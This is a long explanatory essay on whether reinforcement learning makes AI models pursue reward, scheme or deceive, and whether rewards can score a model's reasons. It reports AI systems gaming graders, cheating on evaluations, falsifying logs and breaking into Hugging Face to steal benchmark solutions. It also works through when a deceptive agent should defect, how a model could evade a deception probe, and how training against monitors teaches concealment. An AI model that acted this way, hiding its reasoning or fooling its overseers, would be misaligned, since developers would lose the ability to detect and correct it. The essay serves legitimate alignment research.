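| A high stored reward | Repairs the button or writes the number itself | Puts up the screen if that is easier than the maze | Protects the number, if the computer still stores one |
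| Predictions that match the labels | Forecasts no presses | Forecasts a press whenever the person is fooled | Goes on forecasting |
| To be the policy that training selects | Depends on the training algorithm | Puts up the screen if the press would reinforce its policy | Gains nothing more from presses |
| Gold coins | Goes to the coin | Has no use for the screen | Goes to the coin |

The jammed button matters to the agent that wants training to select it only under some training algorithms. In the simplest policy-gradient method, a reward of zero changes no weights, so the agent loses nothing when the rewards stop. But if the algorithm first subtracts an expected reward of 0.9, a missing press counts as −0.9 and makes each recent action less probable, so the agent has a reason to repair the button.

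### Is "caring about reward" well defined?

Leo Gao has argued that it is unclear what it would mean for a policy to care about reward. In the usual mathematical models, an agent receives its reward through a channel from the environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes such models as treating the agent as if it could act on its environment from the outside. A real agent is part of its environment, and its reward is a physical event there.

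Gao lists policies that a training algorithm might favour. One changes the world as intended, so that the reward function outputs a high value. Others replace the reward function, overwrite the register that stores its output, or make a particular transistor misfire. Each aims at some fact about the world, such as a large number in a certain register, and achieving it helps make the policy the one that training will select next. But an agent whose goal is to be selected can pursue that directly, without any concept of reward.

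This kind of vagueness is often harmless. Someone who "wants money" might want banknotes, a bank balance or the things money buys, but we can still predict that they will take the better-paid of two similar jobs. Similarly, "wants reward" is precise enough as long as the agent's best option is to do the task. It becomes too vague once the agent can alter the computer, because its possible meanings then imply different actions.

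### The case against reward as a target

Turner argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce agents whose main goal is reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward to completing the task when it can have only one. In the maze, such an agent would give up the coin to get the button press.

Turner's main argument follows from his view of reward as a chisel. Suppose training has strengthened an agent's tendency to put rubbish in bins, and the agent then learns that a button triggers the training updates. Pressing the button would make the agent more likely to press it again, but nothing in its training has given it a reason to want that. It even has a reason not to press the button, because if it became a button-presser it would stop putting rubbish in bins. Pope, Turner's collaborator, adds that the agent might still want control of the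 button to prevent anyone from changing its values. An agent that seizes its reward button may therefore be seeking power rather than reward.

Some theorems guarantee that a reinforcement learner will eventually find the policy with the highest reward. Turner replies that their conditions don't hold in the real world, because an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. If an agent never tries pressing a button that gives it reward, it may never learn to press it.

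We can't infer what an agent wants from what training selected it for. This answers a more intuitive objection, that training selects agents for high reward and so should produce agents that pursue reward. If the gold coin is also the only red object in each maze, for example, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Turner also appeals to a loose analogy with evolution. These cases don't rule out trained agents that want reward, and Turner accepts that some might, since some people seem to care strongly about their own reward signals.

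### The case for it

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reach the opposite conclusion about an idealised agent that must learn its goal from its observations. The agent's designers send it a large reward when something in the world satisfies them, but don't tell it what that was. The agent may conclude that they were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this.

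In the maze, the agent could compare the hypothesis that gold coins are good with the hypothesis that button presses are good. A press without a coin would count against the first hypothesis, but nothing would count against the second, because presses are the agent's only evidence about what is good. So the agent has an incentive to take control of the button.

Turner could accept all this, because the argument starts from an agent that tries to work out what its rewards mean and then plans to get more reward. He claims that training doesn't usually produce agents like that. He says much the same about AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to maximise reward. It would seize the button, but he knows of no reason to think that trained networks become more like AIXI as they improve.

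Other critics have disputed this claim. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner had limited his argument to policy-gradient methods that don't use an explicit model of the environment to plan. One critic replied that a network trained with these methods may learn to plan internally, and may then plan for reward. The critic also allowed that a method with explicit planning might produce a model that doesn't pursue reward, so the type of algorithm doesn't settle whether a model will pursue it.

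Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments. In 2022 he was considering agents that start training with no knowledge of reward, which would form other goals before any thought about reward could be reinforced. A language model has already learned from text about rewards, graders and reward-seeking AI systems. If it reasons about its grader while doing a task well, the update can strengthen that reasoning from the start of training.

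An extension of the two-feature agent from the discussion of weights shows why varied training might matter here. Suppose a model trains on 100 kinds of task, and on each one the rewarded action has three features of size 1: one specific to the task, one representing "the user asked for this", and one representing "the grader will reward this". While the updates are small, each adds about the same amount δ to the weight of every feature present. After one update on each kind of task, every task-specific weight is δ, and the two shared weights are 100δ each. The shared features now supply over 99 per cent of the logit, and only they still apply on a new kind of task.

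So varied training favours general motives, a possibility Turner mentioned in 2022. It favours satisfying the grader over satisfying the user only when the rewarded action differs from what the user asked for. If that happens in five of the tasks, the weight on satisfying the user reaches only 95δ, while the weight on satisfying the grader still reaches 100δ.

Turner now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce one spontaneously. He says that to prove him wrong, a model would have to choose reward over task completion more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks, without being told to maximise reward. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing stored values or deceiving whoever assigns the reward.

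### Deceptive alignment

A model can also pursue reward as a means to another goal. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a reward-seeker terminal if it seeks the grader's approval as an end in itself, and instrumental if it seeks approval to protect another objective, for instance by avoiding modification. In the extreme case, which Hubinger and colleagues (2019) called deceptive alignment, a model with a different goal behaves perfectly in training to prevent that goal from being changed.

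Suppose an agent wants as many silver coins as possible over its whole existence, while its trainers reward only gold. It expects to collect N silver coins after training if its goal survives. If it takes a silver coin now and this maze is part of training, the resulting update will cost it a share c of those later coins. Let q be the probability, by its own estimate, that the maze is not part of training. The agent then gains by taking the silver coin only if

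$$(1-q)\,c\,N < 1$$

If N is 10,000 and one slip would destroy the goal completely (c = 1), the agent must be more than 99.99 per cent sure that training is over. If a slip would lose it a thousandth of the later coins, 90 per cent is enough. In either case, as long as the agent can tell that it is being trained, it collects gold throughout training, and every reward it receives is correct on the feedback reading.

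An agent that wants silver only in the present maze has no such reason to wait, and takes the coin at once. The same is true of an agent that doesn't know about the updates, or doesn't expect them ever to stop. The plan could also fail, because rewards for collecting gold strengthen whatever led the agent to the gold, which may include a simple tendency to head for it. After enough updates, that tendency might replace the plan.

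### Which motives does training select?

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, compare these possibilities by asking how well each motive would do in training. They treat an AI system's decisions as the product of many cognitive patterns that gain or lose influence. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions based on a prediction that they will lead to some outcome. It is fit to the extent that those actions increase its influence on the system's behaviour, up to and including deployment.

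Their example is a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for a high score from a reward model. Its actions affect the reward, the reward affects which patterns have influence in deployment, and that influence affects the world. A reward-seeker aims at reward, which is a cause of being selected, while a schemer aims at a consequence of being selected, such as a world with more paperclips in the long run, which it can bring about only if it can still act later.

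Suppose that 5 of 100 coding tasks have a wrong test, which a program can pass only by doing something the user didn't ask for. A reward-seeker passes all 100, and so does a schemer for as long as it thinks it has to go along with training. A model with the intended motive of following the user's instructions passes 95. Training therefore pushes against the intended motive, and developers can reduce this pressure by fixing the tests or by inoculation prompting. A patchwork of narrower motives can also pass all 100 by combining a concern for correct programs with a habit of special-casing wrong tests.

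A motive's fitness can depend on the agent's abilities. For example, a model might be motivated to get a high number in the log file that stores its rewards. If it can't edit the file, its best option is to pass the tests, which also raises the reward used in training, so the motive gains influence. A more capable model might edit the file and ignore the tests. The motive then loses influence if training takes its rewards from somewhere else.

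Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect training always to produce the fittest motive. Many current models probably finish training without ever trying some hacks that would have earned more reward, so they stay close to what they learned from text. A huge number of long-term goals would lead to scheming, which makes schemers more likely if training picks at random among fit motives. But a schemer has to work out why reward serves its goal. A reward-seeker can skip that step, and narrow habits are faster still, so training may favour either over scheming if it selects for faster reasoning.

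When developers test a model before release, they might credibly offer it a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker takes the offer, even if it knows that the developers will then train the tendency away. A schemer has a reason to refuse, and so does a model that wants to keep its influence for its own sake. A developer who discards every model that accepts could therefore be left with either well-motivated models or good schemers. Schemers may still give themselves away by mistaking a test for a real opportunity.

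The motives matter because they lead to different behaviour in deployment. Mallen and Shlegeris expect schemers to seek long-term power, which is useful for almost any long-term goal. It is less clear what a reward-seeker does once nobody is rewarding it. It may behave as if it could still be in training, which would make it easier to control. Højmark and colleagues are more worried, arguing that without a grader, nothing ties a reward-seeker's behaviour to what its developers intend, and that with a flawed grader it will aim for what looks correct.

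The behavioral selection model is more useful for organising the possible motives than for predicting which one will emerge. Several motives are equally fit, so any prediction has to rely on their starting probabilities, which nobody has measured. The model also leaves out the order of events in training. For example, a system penalised for a crude hack early on might never try a subtle version that would have gone unnoticed. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up from May 2026, adds that the most important omission is how a system's motives might change when it reflects on them.

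### Do current models reason about their graders?

People use "reward hacking" to mean two different behaviours, and Turner thinks this has confused the debate. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected test answers into its program. In reward optimisation, the model tries to raise the reward as an end in itself. Specification gaming is common in frontier models, but evidence for reward optimisation is much harder to find.

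In an early test, reported in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tried to lead a version of Claude, step by step, towards modifying its own reward function. The model did so in well under 1 per cent of more than 30,000 trials. Turner counts this in favour of his view, though he notes that a model can also pursue reward without tampering. The result also predates models trained with far more reinforcement learning.

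In March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI described how the reasoning of o3, a 2025 model, changed during such training. OpenAI was training it for capability at that stage and had not yet given it any safety training. The model increasingly reasoned about how someone might be grading or monitoring it, even when the task didn't mention this. They call this metagaming. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model explicitly recognised that it was taking such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Metagaming also became more common in one environment where the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. They report similar increases in more recent training runs.

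This might show only that the model had learned to talk about graders. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether its beliefs about the grader affected what it did. They used further training to give copies of the model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards, and made each copy believe that OpenAI's leadership preferred the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

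| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model also sided with the grader more often as training went on, though the strength of this trend varied. Its choices between two authorities changed little when neither was a grader. Training another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to hack its rewards raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points. This fits the earlier finding that learning to hack can change a model more widely.

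These results are the best evidence that training for reward can make a model care what its grader thinks. They come from intermediate versions of o3 without safety training, so they don't show how the released model behaves. They also don't meet Turner's test, because the models gave the grader what they believed it wanted and didn't interfere with the reward itself. The late model comes close to his 2022 definition in one respect. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually left the task unfinished, against the supposed wishes of OpenAI's leadership. But it could also have kept its promise because it values honesty, and the training documents may have brought honesty to its attention.

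Nor does the experiment separate terminal from instrumental reward-seekers. Both do what they believe the grader rewards, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both.

### What does cheating show about motive?

Recent models also cheat openly. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model it had tested in the same setup. METR counted a model as cheating if it exploited bugs in the evaluation or used strategies that the task disallowed. The cheating made the model's ability hard to measure. METR measures ability by the length of task, in human working hours, that a model completes 50% of the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

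METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so even the measured rate depends partly on the test. OpenAI had to approve METR's post and had the legal right to block some of its conclusions, though METR says it changed none of them because of this review.

Cheating like this is specification gaming, and several of the agents described above would do it. A reward-seeker would cheat to get a better score, and a schemer might cheat to seem more useful. A model might also have picked up a habit of exploiting bugs without representing a grader, or it might believe that its developers want the tests to pass by any means. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that rewarding hard-coded answers could teach a model this belief without changing its motives. Such a model should stop cheating once it is convinced that its developers don't want hard-coded answers, while a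 reward-seeker should continue wherever it expects cheating to improve its score.

Explanations of an agent's motive can change, as they did after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. In August, after an investigation at OpenAI, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, judged that the attack seemed primarily motivated by understanding how the benchmark's scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and they treated it as a risk that the scorer would reject answers obtained by other means, although OpenAI had not set up that check.

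This looks like a strong case of agents that cared about a grader, though they had partly imagined it. But some agents volunteered for experiments that put their own tasks at risk to help the others. An agent that wanted only its own reward would have no obvious reason to do that. These volunteers might have cared about their peers, about beating the scorer, or about a shared project that had started as a way to get reward. The investigation did not cover how the agents came to behave this way, and it relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read the records.

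A model's written reasoning doesn't settle its motive either. Turner lists four explanations for why a model might write that it should do something to get a higher reward. It might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating what it has read about how AI systems think, seeking reward as a means to something else, or seeking it for its own sake. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that responded to almost any mention of reward with layers of guesses about what its testers wanted it to think, which could support nearly any interpretation. Some reasoning also never appears in writing. Højmark and colleagues tested two versions of o3 that reasoned explicitly about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but aimed their final action at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent.

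A test can rule out some motives if different motives would lead to different actions and the model doesn't recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues describe a case where a newer model, GPT-5.5, concluded that a choice between the user's preference and the grader's was a test, and sided with the user. A model that truly preferred to follow the user would have made the same choice.

This also makes improvements hard to interpret. In one of OpenAI's environments, where a model could falsify a log, misbehaviour fell from 95.2 per cent late in o3's capability training to 0.7 per cent in the released model, and metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its metagaming. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were so easy to see, and said it could become more worried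 about a future model that showed far fewer.

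## Can a loss score the reasons behind an action?

An agent that collects gold only until training ends can earn the same rewards as one that simply wants gold, because the person giving the rewards sees where the agent goes but not why. Shah's discussion of his pull-request quiz included a stricter standard, under which feedback is good only if it rewards good outputs that the system chose for good reasons.

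An ordinary reward is a function r(s, a) of the situation s and the action a. The stricter standard needs a reward that also depends on c, the internal cognition that selected the action:

$$r(s, a, c)$$

Such a reward could give 1 to an agent that heads for the gold coin because it is gold, and −1 to one that heads there to protect its plan to collect silver later.

Under the stricter standard, the second agent's deception is a failure of feedback rather than of generalisation, because its trainers should never have rewarded it for gold. Shah points out that providing feedback then includes working out whether a system is deceiving its trainers, a task people have traditionally treated as part of inner alignment. The two agents also now receive different rewards in the same maze, so the training updates can favour one over the other.

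The difficulty is that nobody can observe c directly. Any reward that engineers can build will use some measurement m(c) instead.

### What a reward misses if it sees only behaviour

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on a system's visible actions or the state of the world. A game score is behaviorist, and so is a reward model that scores a chatbot's answer. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he argues that all such rewards will eventually produce systems that pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control. His argument is mainly about future systems that learn somewhat as the brain does, but he thinks it also covers language models if they come to get most of their competence from reinforcement learning.

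His reason is that a penalty for stealing looks the same as a penalty for getting caught stealing. A system can learn to follow a rule only by sometimes breaking it, and its trainers won't catch every case. Suppose it has 100 chances to break a rule and gains 1 each time it does. The trainers watch 95 of those chances and impose a penalty of 10 whenever they see it break the rule.

| Policy | Total reward |
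|---|---|
| Never break the rule | 0 |
| Always break the rule | −850 |
| Break it only when nobody is watching | 5 |

The third policy does best as long as the system can tell when someone is watching. If the trainers watch 99 times out of 100, this policy earns 1 instead of 5, which is still more than the honest policy earns.

Byrnes argues that training won't necessarily favour "follow the rule" just because it is simpler, since reinforcement learners already pick up exceptions when these help to predict reward. His example is learning that it's bad to touch the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue.

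Byrnes is also doubtful about honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave that trainers set up so they can punish a system that takes them. He imagines a prisoner who has tried to escape several times and been harshly punished. If a riot leaves the guards dead, the front door open and a bus waiting to drive to a safe country, the prisoner will get on the bus. The punishments taught him which escapes fail, but he still wants to leave. Byrnes would therefore use honeypots to check a system's motives but wouldn't rely on them to create good motives.

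Byrnes concedes that the simple version of his argument isn't conclusive, since a training run may never find a given strategy for getting more reward. In the comments on *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Shah raised another problem. Rewards in training depend on what a system did over a limited period, currently a short one, so training should reinforce a grab for power only if it increases reward within that period. Byrnes replied that people make plans far longer than anything they have been rewarded for, citing his ten-year-old, who has a 30-year career plan. This shows that a learner can have long-term aims, but it is little evidence of how often training on short tasks would produce them.

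### Rewards that respond to thoughts

Byrnes gives human compassion as an example of a reward that isn't behaviorist. In *Reward Function Design: a starter pack* (2025), he imagines pressing a button that hurts aliens too far away to ever affect him. Nobody would punish him, but thinking about their suffering would still be unpleasant, and he claims that this displeasure is a real reward signal in his brain. If so, the signal responds to what he believes.

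Byrnes uses a simpler case to explain how this could work. Suppose an animal's inborn reward function can detect a large spider in view but can't directly detect one that is nearby and out of sight. If its rewards depended only on what it saw, the animal would feel better as soon as it closed its eyes, and it would learn not to mind hidden spiders. Byrnes proposes that the brain also contains a predictor that learns from visible spiders and then produces the same negative signal when the animal's thoughts resemble those cases.

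With people, he suggests, the brain updates a similar predictor only when another person is present. When nobody is there, the predictor stops updating but still affects the reward. If it kept updating, it would learn that harming absent people brings no unpleasant sights or sounds, and compassion for them would fade.

An AI developer could try to copy this by fitting a measure of intentions in situations where people can verify them, freezing the measure, and using it as a reward elsewhere. But Byrnes's account is a theory of the brain, and he doesn't have a reward function that anyone could run. He also warns that a reward can depend on thoughts without being safe. For example, curiosity rewards depend on thoughts, and he thinks they make alignment harder.

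One reader objected that the argument about getting caught applies here too, because a system might learn to fake the internal sign of sincerity that the reward is based on. Byrnes partly agreed. In the essay's conclusion, he says he hasn't explained in detail how his pessimistic argument fails for rewards that aren't behaviorist.

### Scoring steps and written reasoning

Developers can get a little closer to a system's reasons by scoring the steps it takes. In outcome-based training, the algorithm credits step t with all the reward that follows it:

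$$r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) rewards each step only according to an overseer's approval of it. The overseer may consider the step's long-term effects, but what happens later does not affect that step's reward.

Suppose a coding agent writes a test and then a program, and gets a reward of 1 if the program passes. If it writes a test that accepts anything, its program will pass, and outcome-based training will reinforce the useless test. Under MONA, an overseer who looks at the test can score it 0, and the later pass can't make up for this. The agent no longer has an incentive to set up its own future rewards. But the overseer still scores the test, not the agent's reason for writing it, so the reward is behaviorist by Byrnes's definition. Byrnes's main objection to MONA is that he expects it to make systems less capable. Shah would like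 to use it even though he thinks ordinary training already has a short horizon.

Language models write out their reasoning, so a loss can cover that written reasoning as well as the final answer. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in late 2024, a model first reasons about how a set of safety rules in its prompt applies to each request, then answers. A judge model selects good examples, and the developers train the model to reproduce both the reasoning and the answer without the rules in the prompt.

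The perfect-labels experiment suggests that training on written reasoning can affect what a model does. But a model might also lower the loss on that reasoning by learning to recite the rules while something else determines its answer.

Scoring a model's reasoning for bad intentions is riskier than training the model on examples of good reasoning. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) describes an OpenAI experiment which found that penalising signs of misbehaviour in a model's chain of thought (CoT), the visible reasoning it writes before its answer, can teach the model to misbehave without writing about it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, therefore advised developers in January 2026 to prefer not to train this reasoning to "look nice", all else equal.

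This advice is hard to follow in practice. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to the training signal. Opus 4's reasoning had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic was unclear about whether avoiding this was a priority.

### Changing activations during training

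A model may choose its answers using computations that never appear in its written reasoning. Researchers can look for these computations in the model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes for an input. They often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so they can measure how strongly the concept is present by how far the activations extend along that direction.

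Neel Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) describes three ways to use such measurements. Developers can add them to the loss, use them as a reward, or alter the activations while the model trains.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, alters the activations. Researchers identify directions that represent unwanted concepts. While the model trains, they remove each such direction v (scaled to length 1) from the activations h:

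$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

The researchers remove the concept during training, so the model has to fit the training examples without using it. They stop removing it after training. The examples and the loss function stay the same.

The two-feature agent from the earlier discussion of weights shows why this could change how a model generalises. It represented gold by 1 and the corner by 3, and it learned mostly to seek corners. If the designers set the corner feature to zero during training, its weight never changes, because each update is proportional to the size of the feature. The table shows how likely the agent is to head for each kind of cell if training again stops at a logit of 5. In the last row, the network has a second corner feature, of size 1, that the designers missed.

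| Training | Gold elsewhere | Corner without gold |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62% | 99% |
| Corner feature removed | 99% | 50% |
| Corner feature removed, second one missed | 92% | 92% |

Removing the large corner feature leaves the agent indifferent to empty corners, but each successful trip then raises the logit only a tenth as much, so training takes about ten times as many trips. If the designers miss a feature, much of what the agent learns will rely on that feature instead.

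Nanda, who worked on the method, says it "seems to somewhat work". He expects such techniques to be most effective at shaping how a model generalises, for example by preventing training on bad code from causing broader misalignment.

Persona vectors, from Chen and colleagues (2025), are also directions in a model's activations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that researchers can extract one automatically from a plain description of a personality trait. They compare activations from two groups of responses, one that shows the trait and one that doesn't, and subtract the averages:

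$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no trait}}$$

Adding a positive multiple of v to the activations strengthens the trait, and adding a negative multiple suppresses it. Developers can do this without retraining the model, and can also use the vector to monitor the trait.

Chen and colleagues also used the vectors during training, adding the one for the *unwanted* trait while the model learned from flawed data and removing it afterwards. This resembles inoculation prompting, with a vector in place of the instruction. In the earlier example of a model learning to answer in Spanish, suppose a vector raises the logit by 8 throughout training. The model's general tendency then has to rise only from −5 to −3. Once the vector is removed, the model answers in Spanish 4.7 per cent of the time, compared with 99.3 per cent after ordinary training. A vector that failed to produce the trait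 would give no protection.

Ablation prevents the model from using a concept while it learns, and a persona vector supplies a trait during training so that the weights don't need to change to produce it. Neither method scores a reason, and both require researchers to find the right direction in the model's activations beforehand.

### Probes as rewards

Other researchers have used measurements of activations as rewards. The best-documented example is Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* (2026), which tries to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that language models present as fact. Checking these claims usually takes an expert or a model that can search the web, and both are too slow and expensive to use throughout reinforcement learning. But a model's activations often contain information about whether a claim is true, even when the model makes a false claim.

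Goodfire, a company that works on interpreting neural networks, collected answers to factual questions from Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT and had a second model with web search label the claims in them. It then trained probes, which are small classifiers that take Gemma's activations as input. One probe finds claims that might be false, and a second classifies them as true or false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma writes a correction or a retraction, and two more probes score these to produce the reward.

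Training took about 360 steps and cost roughly $2,500. Goodfire estimates that the same money would have paid for three to five steps with a web-searching model as the judge. On 999 held-out questions, the full system produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than the original model, and it did no worse on standard benchmarks.

Only about 10 percentage points of that reduction come from the trained model being less inclined to make false claims in the first place. Another 12.5 come from fixing individual claims, and 35 come from later text improving once the answer contains a correction. When the untrained model was given the same opportunities to correct itself, improvements in later text gave it a reduction of 24.9 points. The 58 per cent figure also depends on generating up to 32 candidate corrections and choosing the best.

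The probes ran on a frozen copy of the original model, which processed the text that the model in training had written. Goodfire did this so that the model in training couldn't learn to evade the probes by changing its activations. But a frozen copy always computes the same activations for the same text, so the reward depends only on the text, which makes it behaviorist by Byrnes's definition. At the start of training, the two models are identical, so the probes measure what the model in training would compute. As its weights change, the probes increasingly measure only how the original model would have processed its text. Goodfire's experiment therefore shows that activations can be used to judge truthfulness with little compute, but it doesn't test whether a reward can detect a bad motive behind a good answer.

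In a second experiment from 2026, *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* studies Octo-Base, a model that controls a simulated robot. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features, to find features associated with the stage of a task and, in a small pilot, with its outcome. When they used these features as a reward for choosing among candidate actions, the chosen actions scored much higher than randomly selected ones, but the robot didn't succeed more often. A feature can usually accompany success without causing it, so selecting for the feature may not increase success.

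### Changing the measure without changing the thought

Many alignment researchers oppose training on measurements of a model's thoughts. In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), Zvi says that if a model produces output X by method M, and people use technique T to analyse M, they should train only on X. Training on T teaches the model to defeat T, and its developers then lose their way of detecting misbehaviour. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same argument in 2022.

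The objection is that m(c) is another proxy, like the reward models that stop tracking human preferences when optimisation goes too far. A small example shows how this can happen inside a network. Suppose that two activations, h₁ and h₂, both make a model deceive its users, and that the task score is best when they sum to 2. The developers have a probe that reads only h₁, and they add its square to the loss:

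$$L = (h_1 + h_2 - 2)^2 + h_1^2$$

The model starts with both activations at 1, where the loss is 1. If it became honest, both would be 0 and the loss would be 4. But if h₁ falls to 0 and h₂ rises to 2, the loss is 0. The probe then detects no deception, although the model deceives its users as much as before.

Nanda replies that all alignment training puts pressure on some proxy, and that whether this is safe for activations is an empirical question. He adds that gradient descent usually finds the solution that is easiest to learn. In the example, the task rewards deception, so the model can do well only by evading the probe. If an honest strategy did equally well on the task, the probe would only have to be harder to evade than the honest strategy is to learn. Developers might therefore have more success steering a model towards one of two ways of doing a task than penalising the only way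 it knows.

How developers use a probe's score to update the weights may also matter. If they differentiate through the probe, the gradient shows exactly how to change the activations to defeat it. Reinforcement learning gives no such gradient, but Nanda says nobody knows how much harder this makes evasion. One of his readers guessed that reinforcement learning might be worse, because the model could learn an evasion method that works on many probes.

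*Training on interpretability probes is bad in proportion to* argues that the danger depends on how far a model can disguise a feature without impairing its own cognition, and on how strongly training favours having the feature. For example, a model that needs accurate information about what its user believes can't delete that information to satisfy a probe, but it could store it in a different form.

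Byrnes agrees that the straightforward version of the technique is almost certainly a very bad idea for language models. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), he argues that a different kind of system could avoid the most obvious failure. He claims that the brain stores and updates beliefs and desires separately. In his simplified version, b represents a plan on the belief side and the weights w represent desires, so the plan's value is

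$$V = w \cdot b$$

Prediction errors change b, while rewards change only w. A penalty from a probe that reads b would make the plan less attractive without directly changing how the system represents it. In a language model, the same training changes both.

Byrnes soon added a correction. Suppose the system already knows two deceptive plans, one that triggers the probe and one that doesn't. The penalty won't create the second plan, but if the system happens to try it, the reward will make it more common. The system might also reach such a plan gradually, through versions that partly evade the probe. Byrnes thinks the approach is worth studying but accepts that it may not work, and he says that even human compassion is less robust than it looks. A reader suggested that current networks could imitate the separation if reward updated only the weights that hold desires, but admitted that such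 weights may not exist.

Goodfire has also described a plan to split a training update into meaningful components and apply only the ones its developers want. A reader in the discussion *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* objected that this would work only if the developers could correctly interpret every component, since otherwise selection pressure would move to the parts they don't understand. The bottom row of the table about corner features is a small example of this.

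### What would show that the motive changed?

A better score on the measure used in training is poor evidence of a better motive, since both honesty and evasion would improve it. Researchers therefore need detectors that played no part in training. Suppose they think honesty and hidden deception are equally likely, and they have a detector that catches 70 per cent of hidden deception and gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of honest models. If the detector reports nothing, the odds in favour of honesty are

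$$\frac{0.95}{0.30} \approx 3.2$$

or a probability of about 76 per cent. A second detector adds much less if it tends to miss the same cases as the first.

Nanda distinguishes between training against a frozen probe and retraining the probe periodically as the model changes. Retraining probably makes the method more effective, but he worries that it would give the model representations no probe can read. If the probe is frozen, researchers may still be able to train a new one on the finished model. Goodfire reports that its original probes worked equally well on the trained model's own activations, which is encouraging, but its training never penalised those activations directly.

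*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively favours training on some proxies and keeping others for evaluation. One of Nanda's readers doubted that developers would be so careful. He expected them to adopt any method that seemed to solve reward hacking unless someone had shown that it taught concealment, and he complained that OpenAI uses deliberative alignment without having shown that it doesn't teach concealment. Nanda thinks other researchers could test for this fairly easily. He also points out that nobody has a lie detector he trusts, so the test that critics want to protect isn't reliable yet.

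Interventions could provide more direct evidence. If a model's written reasons determine its answers, changing a rule in the reasoning from "refuse" to "help" should change what it does next. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning probably didn't determine it. Researchers could also remove a feature that supposedly represents a good motive from the model's activations and check whether the model's choices change.

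To test the scoring itself, researchers could train two models from the same weights until they behaved equally well on the training tasks, scoring only one for its reasons. They would then put both in new situations where good and bad motives lead to different actions. In the coin maze, they could convince each agent that training was over and leave a silver coin within reach. If only the agent trained without the extra score takes the coin, the score probably changed more than the measure of the other agent's reasons. If neither takes it, both may have good motives, or both may have recognised the test. Goodfire's test questions came from the same collection as its training questions, so they don't provide this kind of evidence.
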